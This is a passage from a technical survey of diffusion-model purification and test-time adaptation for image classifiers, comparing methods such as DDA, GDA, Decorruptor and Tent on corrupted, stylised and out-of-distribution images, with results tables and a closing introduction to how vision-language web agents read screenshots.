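$$x_{t-1}=\tilde x_{t-1}-w\,\nabla_{x_t}\big\|\phi_D(x_{\text{in}})-\phi_D(\hat x)\big\|_2$$

Here $\tilde x_{t-1}$ is the result of the ordinary denoising step, $x_{\text{in}}$ is the input, $\hat x$ is the estimated clean image, and $w$ sets the strength of the pull. The low-pass filter $\phi_D$ shrinks an image by a factor $D$ and enlarges it again, which keeps the layout and discards fine detail. The standard settings are $D=4$ and $w=6$. Shrinking by 4 averages roughly 16 pixels into one, so sensor noise in the input mostly cancels before it can influence the output, while large shapes, such as the outline of a horse, remain.

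On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, DDA raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 18.7% to 29.7%, Swin-T from 33.1% to 40.0% and ConvNeXt-B from 45.6% to 49.4%. In an ablation on shot noise, which imitates low light, ResNet-50 scored 48.7% with both noising and guidance, but only 19.5% with noising and denoising alone and 20.7% with guidance from pure noise. On glass blur, however, ResNet-50 did better without guidance (13.9%) than with it (12.0%), though Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T did better with it.

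The filter that works best for noise works poorly on other corruptions. When Gao and colleagues raised $D$ from 2 to 8, accuracy fell from 50.4% to 40.4% on shot noise but rose from 22.2% to 41.6% on elastic distortion and from 9.5% to 19.7% on glass blur. A stronger filter lets less of the input through, including less of the warping and blur. A developer who knew the corruption in advance could choose a filter to suit it, but DDA uses the same settings for every corruption.

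The averaging in the last step matters more for better classifiers. ConvNeXt-B got 45.6% on the corrupted images, 42.8% on the cleaned ones, and 49.4% when it combined both predictions. With Swin-B, cleaning alone also lowered accuracy (from 40.5% to 38.6%), and combining the predictions raised it (to 44.5%). Choosing whichever prediction was more confident worked almost as well as averaging. For these classifiers, the cleaned image is useful mainly alongside the corrupted one, because the two predictions are wrong on partly different images.

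Averaging also reduces the loss of accuracy on clean photographs. Sastry and colleagues measured ResNet-50's accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test set as 76.2% without DDA, 58.1% with only DDA's output, and 74.4% with the averaged prediction. The diffusion model sometimes adds details that weren't in the original image, as in Gao and colleagues' example of a peacock, where they appear beside the bird.

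Fog remained a problem even with guidance and averaging. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in Yu and colleagues' tests. With 500 images per corruption, differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

| Corruption | Untouched | Plain purification | DDA | Steered by the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.2% | 5.0% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Elastic distortion | 14.6% | 18.6% | 34.2% | 34.6% |
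| JPEG compression | 43.2% | 43.2% | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| Brightness | 54.8% | 42.6% | 55.0% | 53.8% |
| Defocus blur | 12.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Fog | 21.4% | 1.6% | 18.6% | 18.2% |
| Low contrast | 3.0% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Average of all 15 | 18.4% | 12.9% | 31.1% | 33.5% |

The low-pass filter lets fog through unchanged, so the guidance pulls the output towards a foggy image. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, DDA strengthened the frost on a photograph of a salamander until ResNet-50 labelled it "spider web".

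Yu and colleagues tried to fix this by keeping four candidate images at once. At intervals during denoising, their method scores each candidate by how strongly the classifier favours the labels it found plausible for the original input, then drops weak candidates and copies strong ones. This raised average accuracy by only 0.5 points over DDA. The last column of the table shows a version that scores candidates by the true label, which no real system would have. Even this version gained only 2.4 points on average and nothing on fog. Better selection cannot help much if the diffusion model never produces a clear version of the foggy scene, so the third premise, that the model returns a clean input with the right label, fails here too.

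DDA also helps with some corruptions outside ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-W, whose photographs carry a watermark that misleads many classifiers, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 47.4% to 58.3%. On ImageNet-C-bar it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 25.8% to 29.4% but slightly lowered that of Swin-T (44.2% to 43.8%) and ConvNeXt-T (47.2% to 46.3%), so the gains on ImageNet-C do not carry over to every new corruption.

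DDA is also slow. On Gao and colleagues' hardware, it took 13.5 seconds per image, faster than plain purification (31.7 seconds) but much slower than MEMO (0.7 seconds). A faster sampler reduced DDA's time to 2.4 seconds but lowered its accuracy to 27.0%. Sastry and colleagues needed up to a week on eight GPUs to run DDA on ImageNet-C and the clean test set.

### Sketches, paintings and other styles

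To make a pencil drawing of a horse look like a photograph, a purifier has to add colour and texture everywhere while keeping the outline. If it adds only a small amount of noise, the output still looks like a drawing, and DDA's guidance pulls the output towards the drawing's white background.

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GDA*, replaced the low-pass filter with three other forms of guidance. Their method, generalized diffusion adaptation, applies all three at every denoising step:

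- For style, it uses CLIP to measure how well the picture matches a phrase such as "photo-realistic", and pushes the picture towards a better match.
- For content, it compares features of small patches inside the diffusion network and keeps each patch of the output similar to the same patch of the input.
- For the label, it makes 16 altered copies of the picture, averages the classifier's probabilities $\bar p$ over them, and lowers the entropy $-\sum_y \bar p(y)\log\bar p(y)$.

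The entropy is low when the classifier confidently gives the same answer for every copy. It is 0.69 if the classifier labels half the copies a horse and half a donkey. It is zero if the classifier labels them all a horse, but also if it labels them all a donkey, so this guidance can reinforce a mistake. At the end, the method keeps the original or the cleaned picture, whichever gives the classifier's answer lower entropy.

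Tsai and colleagues tested it on three collections. ImageNet-Rendition has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renderings of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 sketches. Stylized-ImageNet contains photographs repainted by software, which distorts the texture but mostly keeps the shapes.

| Images | Cleaning | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendition | none | 37.0% | 49.8% | 43.6% | 72.7% |
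| | DDA | 42.0% | 51.8% | 42.1% | 70.6% |
| | GDA | 44.5% | 52.4% | 47.6% | 76.5% |
| Sketch | none | 23.0% | 35.4% | 29.0% | 50.7% |
| | DDA | 23.5% | 34.0% | 27.1% | 44.9% |
| | GDA | 25.5% | 38.5% | 35.9% | 55.5% |
| Stylized | none | 16.5% | 35.3% | 27.3% | 22.4% |
| | DDA | 19.2% | 27.8% | 18.8% | 21.7% |
| | GDA | 23.0% | 41.6% | 32.3% | 25.1% |

GDA raised accuracy in all twelve combinations, by 2.5 to 7.5 points. Plain purification mostly lowered accuracy or made no difference. For example, it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches from 23.0% to 13.9%. The entropy term seems to account for much of GDA's gain, since ResNet-50's accuracy on Rendition was 39.4% without it and 44.5% with it.

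The size of these gains depends on tuning, because Tsai and colleagues set the weights of the three terms separately for each dataset. They gave the style term a weight of 5,000 on Rendition, which was the best value in their test on those images, and 1,000 on sketches. With a weight of 1,000 on Rendition, ResNet-50 scored 38.6%, below DDA's 42.0% and only slightly above the 37.0% it got without cleaning. A system that does not know what style of image comes next would have to use one compromise setting, and its gains would probably be smaller.

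GDA already needs CLIP for its style term, and CLIP can classify images itself. Without any cleaning, CLIP got 72.7% on Rendition and 50.7% on sketches (CLIP column), while ResNet-50 got 44.5% and 25.5% after GDA. A developer who can run CLIP would do better to classify with it directly, except on stylized images, where ConvNeXt-T was more accurate. GDA also needs the classifier's gradients, so it loses purification's advantage of working with any classifier unchanged.

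GDA adds less on ordinary corruptions. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, it scored 31.8% with ResNet-50 and 44.8% with ConvNeXt-T, compared with 29.7% and 44.2% for DDA. Its larger lead at medium severity may partly reflect that Tsai and colleagues ran DDA there with only 10 denoising steps. Cutting DDA from 50 steps to 10 lowered its accuracy on Rendition from 42.0% to 24.2%. GDA takes about 3.5 seconds per image.

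### Faster methods and training on damaged images

Sastry and colleagues save time more simply, with a test-time ensemble that runs about ten times as fast as DDA. It adds noise to the input at nine levels, from step 50 to step 450, denoises each copy in a single step, and averages the classifier's predictions over these copies and the original.

On ImageNet-C, the ensemble raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.9% to 27.1%, a little below the 30.6% reached by DDA with averaging. It lowered the accuracy of the stronger ViT-B/16 vision transformer from 50.8% to 48.3%. Most of that loss probably comes from smooth corruptions. On low-contrast images, for example, the ensemble reduced the transformer's accuracy from 56.8% to 18.9%. On Rendition, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about two points and left the transformer's almost unchanged.

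In *Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation*, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced Decorruptor. They started from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that works on a compressed version of the picture, and trained it further on pairs of clean and damaged ImageNet photographs. They made the damaged versions by mixing in fractals and other patterns and by applying random image transformations used in self-supervised learning. The model receives the damaged picture and the fixed instruction "Clean the image", and learns to produce the clean one. A second round of training cuts the number of denoising steps from 20 to 4. As in DDA, the classifier averages its predictions for the original and cleaned pictures.

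With eight cleaned versions per input, Decorruptor reached 34.2% accuracy on ImageNet-C with ResNet-50 and took 0.25 seconds per image, compared with 19.5 seconds for DDA on the same hardware. The gain on ImageNet-C-bar was much larger. Using four cleaned versions raised accuracy from 25.8% to 47.1% for ResNet-50 and from 47.2% to 58.6% for ConvNeXt-T, while DDA slightly lowered ConvNeXt-T's accuracy.

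Decorruptor also improved accuracy on the smooth corruptions where purification had failed, which suggests that diffusion models struggle with fog only when they haven't been trained on corrupted images. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 19.1% to 36.4% on fog and from 3.6% to 32.6% on low contrast, but it barely changed on motion blur (11.8% to 12.4%) or glass blur (7.6% to 8.0%). DDA's guidance may be part of the reason it does poorly on fog. By LPIPS, a measure of visual distance, DDA's outputs were closer to the corrupted images (0.42) than to the clean originals (0.61), while outputs from the 20-step version of Decorruptor were equally far from both (about 0.57).

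Decorruptor is not purification in the sense used so far, because its training pairs show the diffusion model what damage looks like. It is therefore not zero-shot, even though the classifier stays frozen and the training damage does not copy the test corruptions. The choice of training damage also matters a lot. The 20-step version scored 30.5% on ImageNet-C when trained with both mixed-in patterns and random transformations, 28.2% with the patterns alone and 20.4% with the transformations alone, barely above the classifier's 18.7% without Decorruptor. Users therefore have to guess, at least roughly, which kinds of damage to expect.

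### Compared with changing the classifier

The main alternative to denoising the input at test time is to update the classifier's weights, as Tent does batch by batch. Gao and colleagues found that Tent was 8 to 13 points more accurate than DDA on all seven classifiers when each batch had 64 images with the same corruption and shuffled classes. ConvNeXt-B reached 59.1% accuracy with Tent and 49.4% with DDA.

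Tent can lose this advantage when the images are ordered or batched differently. When the images were sorted by class, so that each batch contained only two or three classes, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 10.4% and Swin-T's to 7.6%, both well below the accuracy of the unadapted networks. With one image per batch, ResNet-50 scored 11.4%. DDA's results do not change under these conditions. When Gao and colleagues mixed all 15 corruptions together in shuffled batches, Tent scored 6.5% with ResNet-50 and 36.9% with Swin-T, both lower than DDA, but it still beat DDA with ConvNeXt-T, 47.4% to 44.2%.

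Tent's collapse may be partly due to the version that Gao and colleagues tested. They added a term that rewards varied predictions within a batch, which is the wrong goal when the batch holds only two or three classes. In the newer networks, they also updated every layer except the last, whereas the original method updates only a few parameters. Tsai and colleagues instead reset the network after every batch of 16 images. With this setup, Tent scored 43.9% at medium severity with ResNet-50, compared with 41.7% for GDA and 41.4% for MEMO.

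Later weight-updating methods extended their lead over diffusion denoising. In Oh and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-C, DeYO reached 48.6%, while Decorruptor's best result with ResNet-50 was 34.2%. Adding the 20-step Decorruptor's predictions raised Tent from 43.0% to 45.5% and DeYO from 48.6% to 49.5%. *Exploring Structured Semantic Priors Underlying Diffusion Score for Test-time Adaptation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a diffusion model to guide the weight updates themselves.

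Several 2026 methods continue in this direction. *IMSE* (2026) updates a vision transformer and tests it on corruptions rendered from the scene's 3D geometry, which makes them more realistic. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) trains one adapter on the fifteen standard corruptions and tests it on four others, so it also relies on seeing corruptions beforehand.

Updating a model remains risky. *WISE-ATTA* (2026), which obtains a few true labels during use, found that changing only the classifier's final layer was most stable and that changing deeper layers often lowered accuracy. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares Tent and two similar methods with an unchanged classifier, one condition at a time.

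A developer can also change the classifier before deployment. Sastry and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained partly on images distorted with AugMix and DeepAugment. Without test-time processing, it scored 39.5% on ImageNet-C, nearly nine points above an ordinary ResNet-50 with DDA and averaging. Its clean accuracy was only 0.3 points below the ordinary network's. Adding DDA raised its ImageNet-C accuracy to 44.8%.

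| Method, with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity | What it changes | Accuracy | Time added per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 18.7% | none |
| Plain purification (Gao and colleagues) | input | 16.8% | 31.7 s |
| MEMO (Gao and colleagues) | weights | 24.7% | 0.7 s |
| DDA (Gao and colleagues) | input | 29.7% | 13.5 s |
| GDA (Tsai and colleagues) | input | 31.8% | 3.5 s |
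| Decorruptor, eight versions (Oh and colleagues) | input, after training on damage | 34.2% | 0.25 s |
| Tent, shuffled batches of 64 (Gao and colleagues) | weights | 37.8% | about 0.05 s |
| AugMix and DeepAugment (Sastry and colleagues) | training | 39.5% | none |

The times come from different hardware, so only large differences between them mean anything.

Purification also helps less as classifiers improve. In Gao and colleagues' tests, DDA raised accuracy by 11.0 points for ResNet-50, 6.9 for Swin-T and 3.8 for ConvNeXt-B. With ViT-B/16, Sastry and colleagues measured a gain of 2.2 points on ImageNet-C and a loss of 2.0 on clean photographs, both with averaging. At those rates, DDA would raise ViT-B/16's overall accuracy only if nearly half of incoming photographs were damaged as badly as the worst images in ImageNet-C. For ResNet-50, one in eight would be enough.

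Updating a strong model's weights does not always improve accuracy much either. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports that CLIP identifies 84.4% of a set of computer-rendered objects without adaptation, 84.9% with Tent and 86.0% with the paper's own method.

Input cleaning therefore makes most sense for a developer who has a weak classifier, cannot retrain or replace it, and receives images one at a time. In that situation, DDA helps a great deal with sensor noise, without training the diffusion model on damaged images. Only the editor trained on damaged images has worked for fog and low contrast, and neither method helps much with motion blur.

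## Inputs unlike the diffusion model's own training data

Plain purification failed on fog even though the diffusion model's training set is full of clear scenes. Other inputs show things that the training set hardly contains. For these inputs, the third premise, that the diffusion model returns a clean input with the right label, is weakest, because even the correct clean version is rare or missing in the model's prior.

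### A fox among cats and dogs

Suppose a developer trains a diffusion model only on photographs of cats and dogs, then uses it to denoise inputs to a classifier that has a class for foxes. Someone submits a slightly grainy photograph of a fox. In the Bayes formula, a fox is the candidate closest to the noisy input, but it has very low probability under the prior.

Suppose the fox's strongest rival is a dog in the same pose against the same background, at a squared distance of 100 on the −1 to 1 scale. In a 32 by 32 picture, that is a difference of about 23 levels out of 255 per colour value. Suppose also that the dog is $10^{20}$ times likelier than the fox under the prior. At step 100, closeness typically favours the fox by a factor of about $10^{189}$, so the purifier returns the fox. At step 300, closeness favours the fox by only about $10^{14}$, so the dog is likelier overall by more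 than 100,000 to 1. The dog becomes likelier than the fox around step 270.

With these invented numbers, a perfect multi-step purifier at step 300 returns a sharp, natural-looking image of a dog, perhaps with reddish fur, and the classifier labels it "dog" with high confidence. Nothing in the output shows that the input was a fox, and a majority vote doesn't help because nearly every run returns a dog.

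A prior that assigned foxes zero probability would rule them out even at low noise. Real networks don't exclude unfamiliar content so completely, and only experiments can show how much probability they assign to it.

### Purifiers trained on other datasets

Du and colleagues tested this by defending a CIFAR-10 classifier with diffusion models trained on other data. One model was trained on FOOD, a collection of food pictures, and another on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with pictures from ImageNet. The classifier alone got 95.10% of the 510 test images right. The table gives results for fifty purifications per image at a budget of 8/255.

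| Diffusion model trained on | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, exact gradient | Robust accuracy, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 35.48% | 76.47% |
| CINIC-10 | 90.43% | 37.89% | 43.33% |
| FOOD | 82.75% | 7.65% | 36.86% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the defence works only to the extent that the two datasets are similar. The exact-gradient results fit that conclusion, though two cases are weak evidence for a general rule. CINIC-10 also contains the CIFAR-10 images, so it is hardly an unfamiliar dataset. Its 2.4-point lead over the matched model is about the size of the sampling error.

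The model trained on food pictures still preserved most of the labels on clean images. The noise was too weak for it to turn frogs into food, which the fox example might lead readers to expect. But the robustness disappeared. Under BPDA, an attack that ignores the purifier's gradient, even the CINIC-10 model did 33 points worse than the matched one, and Du and colleagues don't explain why.

*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports a similar pattern for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size and style with 100 different classes. The attacks used only the classifier, so the robust accuracies are much higher than they would be under an adaptive attack.

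| Images | DiffPure's diffusion model trained on | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 89.58% | 89.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.50% | 69.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 61.98% | 61.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.00% | 40.00% |

These results don't support the paper's explanation for the weaknesses of diffusion purifiers, which is that they push unseen images towards the nearest training images. A purifier that pushed lamps and oranges towards CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles would greatly reduce clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, but clean accuracy was 81.00%, almost the same as with no purifier (81.66%) and far better than with the matched one. The mismatched purifiers seem to have changed the images too little to remove the attack. The mismatched figures are all multiples of half a percent, so the test may have used only a few hundred images.

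DISCO, which purifies images without a diffusion model, transferred better in this test, though Lee and Kim later reduced its robust accuracy to zero with an adaptive attack. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.44% after training on CIFAR-100 and 85.33% after training on CIFAR-10. But DISCO trains on pairs of attacked and clean images, so it probably learns what attacks look like as well as the pictures themselves.

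An input can also be unfamiliar to the diffusion model but not to the classifier. Developers often train classifiers on images with randomly altered colours, but usually avoid this for diffusion models, which would learn to generate the odd colours. The same researchers recoloured ImageNet photographs to match 20 target images. Three diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure, lost about twice as much accuracy on these images as the researchers' own purifier, which uses no diffusion model.

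### Mismatched priors measured against the truth

Image reconstruction is a cleaner test because researchers start from a known image $x$ and can compare the result with it. They simulate an incomplete measurement $y=A(x)+\text{noise}$, where $A$ might delete pixels, blur the picture or keep only part of a scanner's signal. A solver then looks for an image that fits $y$ and is plausible under the diffusion model's prior. Purification is close to the special case in which $A$ changes nothing and the purifier adds the noise.

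A diffusion model trained on very different images can still be a surprisingly good prior for restoration. In *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) deleted a large share of a face photograph's pixels at random and rebuilt the picture with a model trained on bedrooms. The bedroom model reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 32.76 decibels (dB), compared with 33.78 dB for a face model. A 3 dB increase in PSNR means half the squared error. A standard solver with a full 1,000-step face model reached only 31.98 dB, though its lower score is partly due to the solver rather than the prior.

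Jia and colleagues explain this with a bound. They model the prior as a set of $M$ candidate images with some spread around each, and show that the probability of settling on the wrong candidate is at most

$$C\,M\,e^{-\delta m}$$

$m$ is the number of measured values, and $\delta$ is how much worse the second-best candidate fits than the best, averaged over those values. The constant $C$ limits how unequal the candidates' prior weights can be. The prior's preferences enter only through $C$, while the evidence from the measurement grows exponentially with $m$. A 256 by 256 colour picture with 70% of its pixels missing has about 60,000 measured values. Shrinking the full picture by a factor of 16 in each direction leaves 768.

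Their second explanation is that the priors differ less than they appear to. The similarity between pixels fell with distance at almost the same rate in images generated by the bedroom and face models (correlation 0.9987). A model trained on bedrooms has therefore learned a good deal about edges and smooth surfaces that also holds for faces.

This may explain the results of the purifier trained on food. At low noise, the noisy input is a very informative measurement of the image, so the content survives even under the wrong prior. But the measurement also includes the attacker's perturbation, and removing that depends mostly on the prior. A purifier with an unsuitable prior can therefore return a recognisable frog with much of the attack still in it.

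When the measurement leaves a large gap, the prior has to fill it. Jia and colleagues cut a square hole, 60% of the image's width and height, out of photographs of churches, and a model trained on faces filled it with something face-like. That mismatch was obvious, but a viewer might not notice a subtler one, such as a dog in place of a fox.

The medical evidence is mixed, apparently for the same reason. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Diffusion Model-Based Methods to Distribution Shifts in Medical Imaging*, trained a diffusion model on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of knees and used it on brain scans without further training. It beat the baselines, including a network trained specifically to reconstruct knee scans, but did worse than them on complex-valued measurements, which are closer to what a scanner records. They did not compare it with a diffusion model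 trained on brain scans, so it is unknown how much the mismatch affected its performance.

*Bayesian model selection and misspecification testing in imaging inverse problems* (2025) used a model trained on brain scans to reconstruct knees. The model often added gyri, the folds on the brain's surface. A reconstruction can have lower average pixel error than a crude baseline and still show anatomy that the patient doesn't have.

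Failures can also be much cruder. *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026) compares several methods on brain scans that differ from the training scans in anatomy and contrast. One competing method, DJS, had a negative average PSNR in most settings, meaning its squared error was larger than a blank image's. The paper's models, which use small learned filters, beat a classical method with no learned prior by around 2 dB.

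### Refining the prior during reconstruction

If the prior is wrong, one remedy is to change the diffusion model while it works on the image. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation Improves Inverse Problem Solving With Patch-Based Diffusion Models*, started from a model trained on synthetic pictures of randomly placed ellipses and used it on body scans from computed tomography (CT). Every few denoising steps, their method does the following:

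1. The network estimates the clean image from the current noisy one.
2. A few optimisation steps adjust this estimate to fit the measurement $y$.
3. The method updates all the network's weights to reduce the remaining mismatch, $\|y-A\hat x\|^2$.
4. Denoising continues with the updated network.

The network works on patches of 64 by 64 pixels instead of the whole picture, so one image provides many small training examples. This reduces the risk that the network memorises the image. More views mean more X-ray measurements from different angles. The preprint *Patch-Based Diffusion Models Beat Whole-Image Models for Mismatched Distribution Inverse Problems* (2024) gives the following PSNR figures, averaged over ten test images.

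| Prior | 20 views | 60 views |
|---|---|---|
| No trained prior (a hand-designed denoiser) | 30.20 dB | 36.75 dB |
| Ellipses, whole pictures | 28.11 dB | 33.10 dB |
| Ellipses, patches | 27.44 dB | 33.97 dB |
| Ellipses, patches, refined on each measurement | 33.77 dB | 41.45 dB |
| Real CT scans, patches | 34.02 dB | 41.70 dB |

Without refinement, the mismatched prior was worse than no trained prior, even with 60 views, so the encouraging result of the bedroom experiment doesn't extend to every mismatch. The ellipses have flat interiors with none of the fine texture of a body scan, so the two probably don't share local structure the way bedrooms and faces do. Refinement recovered nearly all of the loss, and Hu and colleagues found that it improved even a model trained on the right kind of scan.

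Refinement changes the model's weights, which has drawbacks. Hu and colleagues list slow runtime and the lack of any uncertainty estimate among the limitations. Wang and Bouman (2026), in *When the Prior Is Wrong*, add that such methods need careful tuning to avoid overfitting the measurement. They also point out that the refined network may no longer represent any coherent prior, and that its architecture largely determines the direction in which it changes. This makes it hard to say what assumptions the reconstruction rests on.

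Refinement has a more basic problem in purification. In a CT scan, $A$ is known from the physics, and the measurement is reliable up to ordinary noise. An attacked photograph has been tampered with, so training the network to agree with it would teach the network to reproduce the attack. In thick fog, $A$ is unknown, and a network adjusted to fit the picture would learn to reproduce the fog.

Wang and Bouman instead change the prior only in ways that the user specifies beforehand. They train a diffusion model on a family of priors, each with a different strength of one suspected error, then estimate which strengths fit the observation. They applied this to the black hole M87\*, whose true appearance nobody knows and for which researchers have used priors learned from physical simulations. The data from April 5 and 6, 2017 favoured more compact extra emission than most simulated observations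 did. The extra emission lay southwest of the ring on all four observing days and did not appear in reconstructions that used the ordinary simulation prior. The data were inconclusive about whether the image should be more elliptical, because the telescopes' measurements are not very sensitive to ellipticity.

A prior can remove a real feature that its simulations lack, just as the fox was lost in the cat-and-dog example. But the method can test only for errors that somebody has thought of, so the developer in that example would have had to anticipate foxes.

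### Reconstruction error as a warning

A diffusion model should be worse at reconstructing inputs unlike its training data, so its reconstruction error could be used to detect them. The usual method adds noise to the input $x$, denoises it in one step to get $\hat x$, and averages $\|\hat x-x\|^2$ over noise draws and noise levels. It needs no labels and no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

The score can fail badly. Researchers compare such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (*DUO*, 2026) tested their own detector and an earlier reconstruction-based one, DDPM-OOD, on 12 pairs of datasets, some of which are shown in the table.

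| Diffusion model trained on | Unfamiliar images | DDPM-OOD | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | faces | 0.496 | 0.544 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | | 0.817 | 0.897 |

House numbers are easy to tell from animals and vehicles. Images of similar things are much harder to tell apart, as with the fox. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar images catches only about 11% of unfamiliar ones at an AUROC of 0.618, and about half at 0.876.

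Javid and colleagues show why the error can even be lower for unfamiliar images. For an ideal denoiser, the average error on unfamiliar images minus the average error on familiar ones is

$$V_{\text{new}}(t)-V_{\text{train}}(t)+\frac{(1-\alpha_t)^2}{\alpha_t}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla\log p_t-\nabla\log q_t\big\|^2$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the distributions of noisy familiar and unfamiliar images. $V$ is the uncertainty about the clean image that remains for a denoiser trained on the right data. The last term is the penalty for using the wrong prior and is never negative. But if the unfamiliar images are plain and easy to denoise, $V_{\text{new}}$ can be so much smaller than $V_{\text{train}}$ that the total is negative.

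In the two-coordinate example, horses lie at +1 on the class coordinate, trucks at −1, and an unfamiliar object at 0. At $\sigma=2$, noise hides the class, so the ideal one-step denoiser returns a value near 0. Its average squared error is 0.80 for a real horse but only 0.17 for the unfamiliar object. At $\sigma=0.25$, the error is almost zero for the horse and about 0.81 for the unfamiliar object, so the score separates them correctly.

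However, weak noise does not always expose unfamiliar pictures. A real network may rebuild them well at low noise because most of the picture is still visible and the local structure is familiar. DUO therefore also measures how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the noisy input. In the example at $\sigma=2$, this response is strongest near 0, where a small change shifts the answer most between horse and truck. DUO takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 3.62 for DDPM-OOD. It detects unfamiliar images better on average, but is still close to chance on faces with a model trained on CIFAR-100.

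The brain and knee study uses another test for a wrong prior. It splits one measurement into two noisier copies, one much noisier than the other, reconstructs several images from each, and compares the two sets. The sets look alike if the prior is right, but a wrong prior makes the model add different details to each. The researchers set the alarm threshold at the level that 5% of familiar images exceed. The test flagged all 50 knee scans as unsuitable for the brain model, with false alarms on at most 4% of brain scans.

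Milder mismatches were harder to detect when the measurement was poor. For a model trained on photographs of faces, the test flagged 87% of faces from artworks under slight blur, 73% under moderate blur and 60% under heavy blur. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 15 images. The trend is still a concern, because heavier damage leaves more for the prior to fill in and also makes a wrong prior harder to detect.

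### Deciding when not to purify

A system could use one of these scores to purify only familiar images and pass unfamiliar ones straight to the classifier. The fox would then reach the classifier unaltered. There seems to be no published test of this approach.

The most closely related work is in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from a fixed record of past behaviour. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses a diffusion model's reconstruction error to flag actions and situations unlike those in the record, so that training can treat them selectively. The method needs only one denoising pass per sample, but in this setting no one is trying to fool the detector.

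An attacker could exploit a gate that lets unfamiliar images skip purification. Those images go to an undefended classifier, which PGD can fool almost every time, so the attacker would need only one perturbation that both raises the unfamiliarity score and changes the label. Refusing to classify flagged images, or sending them to a person, would close this route but would also reject some legitimate images.

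Even without an attacker, the gate has to tell a clean picture of something unfamiliar from a damaged picture of something familiar. A horse in heavy sensor noise may be as hard to rebuild as a clean fox, but purification would help the horse and could ruin the fox. The AUROC figures above come from clean images, so they don't measure how well any detector makes this distinction. An easier precaution is to keep the added noise low and average the classifier's predictions for the original and purified images, as DDA does. This limits the harm from a substitution even if nothing detects it.

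### Broader priors

The simplest way to handle the fox is to use a diffusion model trained on data that includes foxes. Large text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion were trained on billions of captioned pictures, so few everyday subjects are missing. The CINIC-10 result is modest evidence that more varied training data need not hurt performance, since that model matched the specialised one on clean images and under exact gradients. Jia and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as a prior for ImageNet photographs, and it gave accurate reconstructions from informative measurements even with only a few denoising steps.

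Medical researchers have tried the same idea on a smaller scale. *Investigating the Feasibility of Patch-based Inference for Generalized Diffusion Priors* (2025) describes one prior trained on about 289,000 MRI images of brains, knees, prostates and other parts of the body, meant to replace a separate model for each.

It is hard to tell whether a very broad model generalises or was simply trained on similar images. Earlier work used Stable Diffusion to reconstruct MRI scans, which seemed to show that a model of ordinary pictures can cope with medical ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025) points out that Stable Diffusion's training set, LAION-5B, was not curated and inevitably contains some MRI images. The study instead trained its network on CelebA-HQ, a curated set of celebrity portraits, to be sure that it had never processed a scan. Where the ability comes from doesn't matter to a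 developer if the images to be purified are also well represented in the training data, but a hospital with an unusual scanner can't assume that its scans are.

Broad training data also makes the prior a weaker filter. A model trained on a wide range of pictures gives some probability to foggy photographs, heavily compressed ones and pictures with watermarks, so by the Bayes formula it is less likely to remove such damage. Even Decorruptor, which is built on Stable Diffusion, needed training on damaged images to handle fog. Broader data also increases the number of candidates $M$ in Jia and colleagues' bound, so there are more plausible wrong answers at high noise. For the fox, those might include a coyote or a red panda as well as a dog.

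A broad prior also makes it harder to define which inputs are unfamiliar. DUO needs a diffusion model trained on the familiar data, and Javid and colleagues leave its extension to large general-purpose models for future work. If a developer replaced the cat-and-dog model with Stable Diffusion, fewer foxes would be turned into dogs, but the remaining errors would be harder to detect.

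## Text and screenshots, where small details decide the answer

The second premise, that the label survives the noise, is harder to satisfy when the downstream model has to read text, or when the answer depends on one small photo on a busy page. The fox in the previous example stayed recognizable under moderate noise because the whole animal is evidence for its label, whereas a printed 8 differs from a 3 by two short strokes.

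### How a model reads a web page

A vision-language model takes an image and text and replies in text. People use it to answer questions about photographs, or in web agents that operate a browser for them. In the agents described in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), software takes a screenshot, lists the elements that the agent could click, and gives both to the model. The model might reply that the next action is to click element 21. The software then clicks it and repeats the process on the next page.

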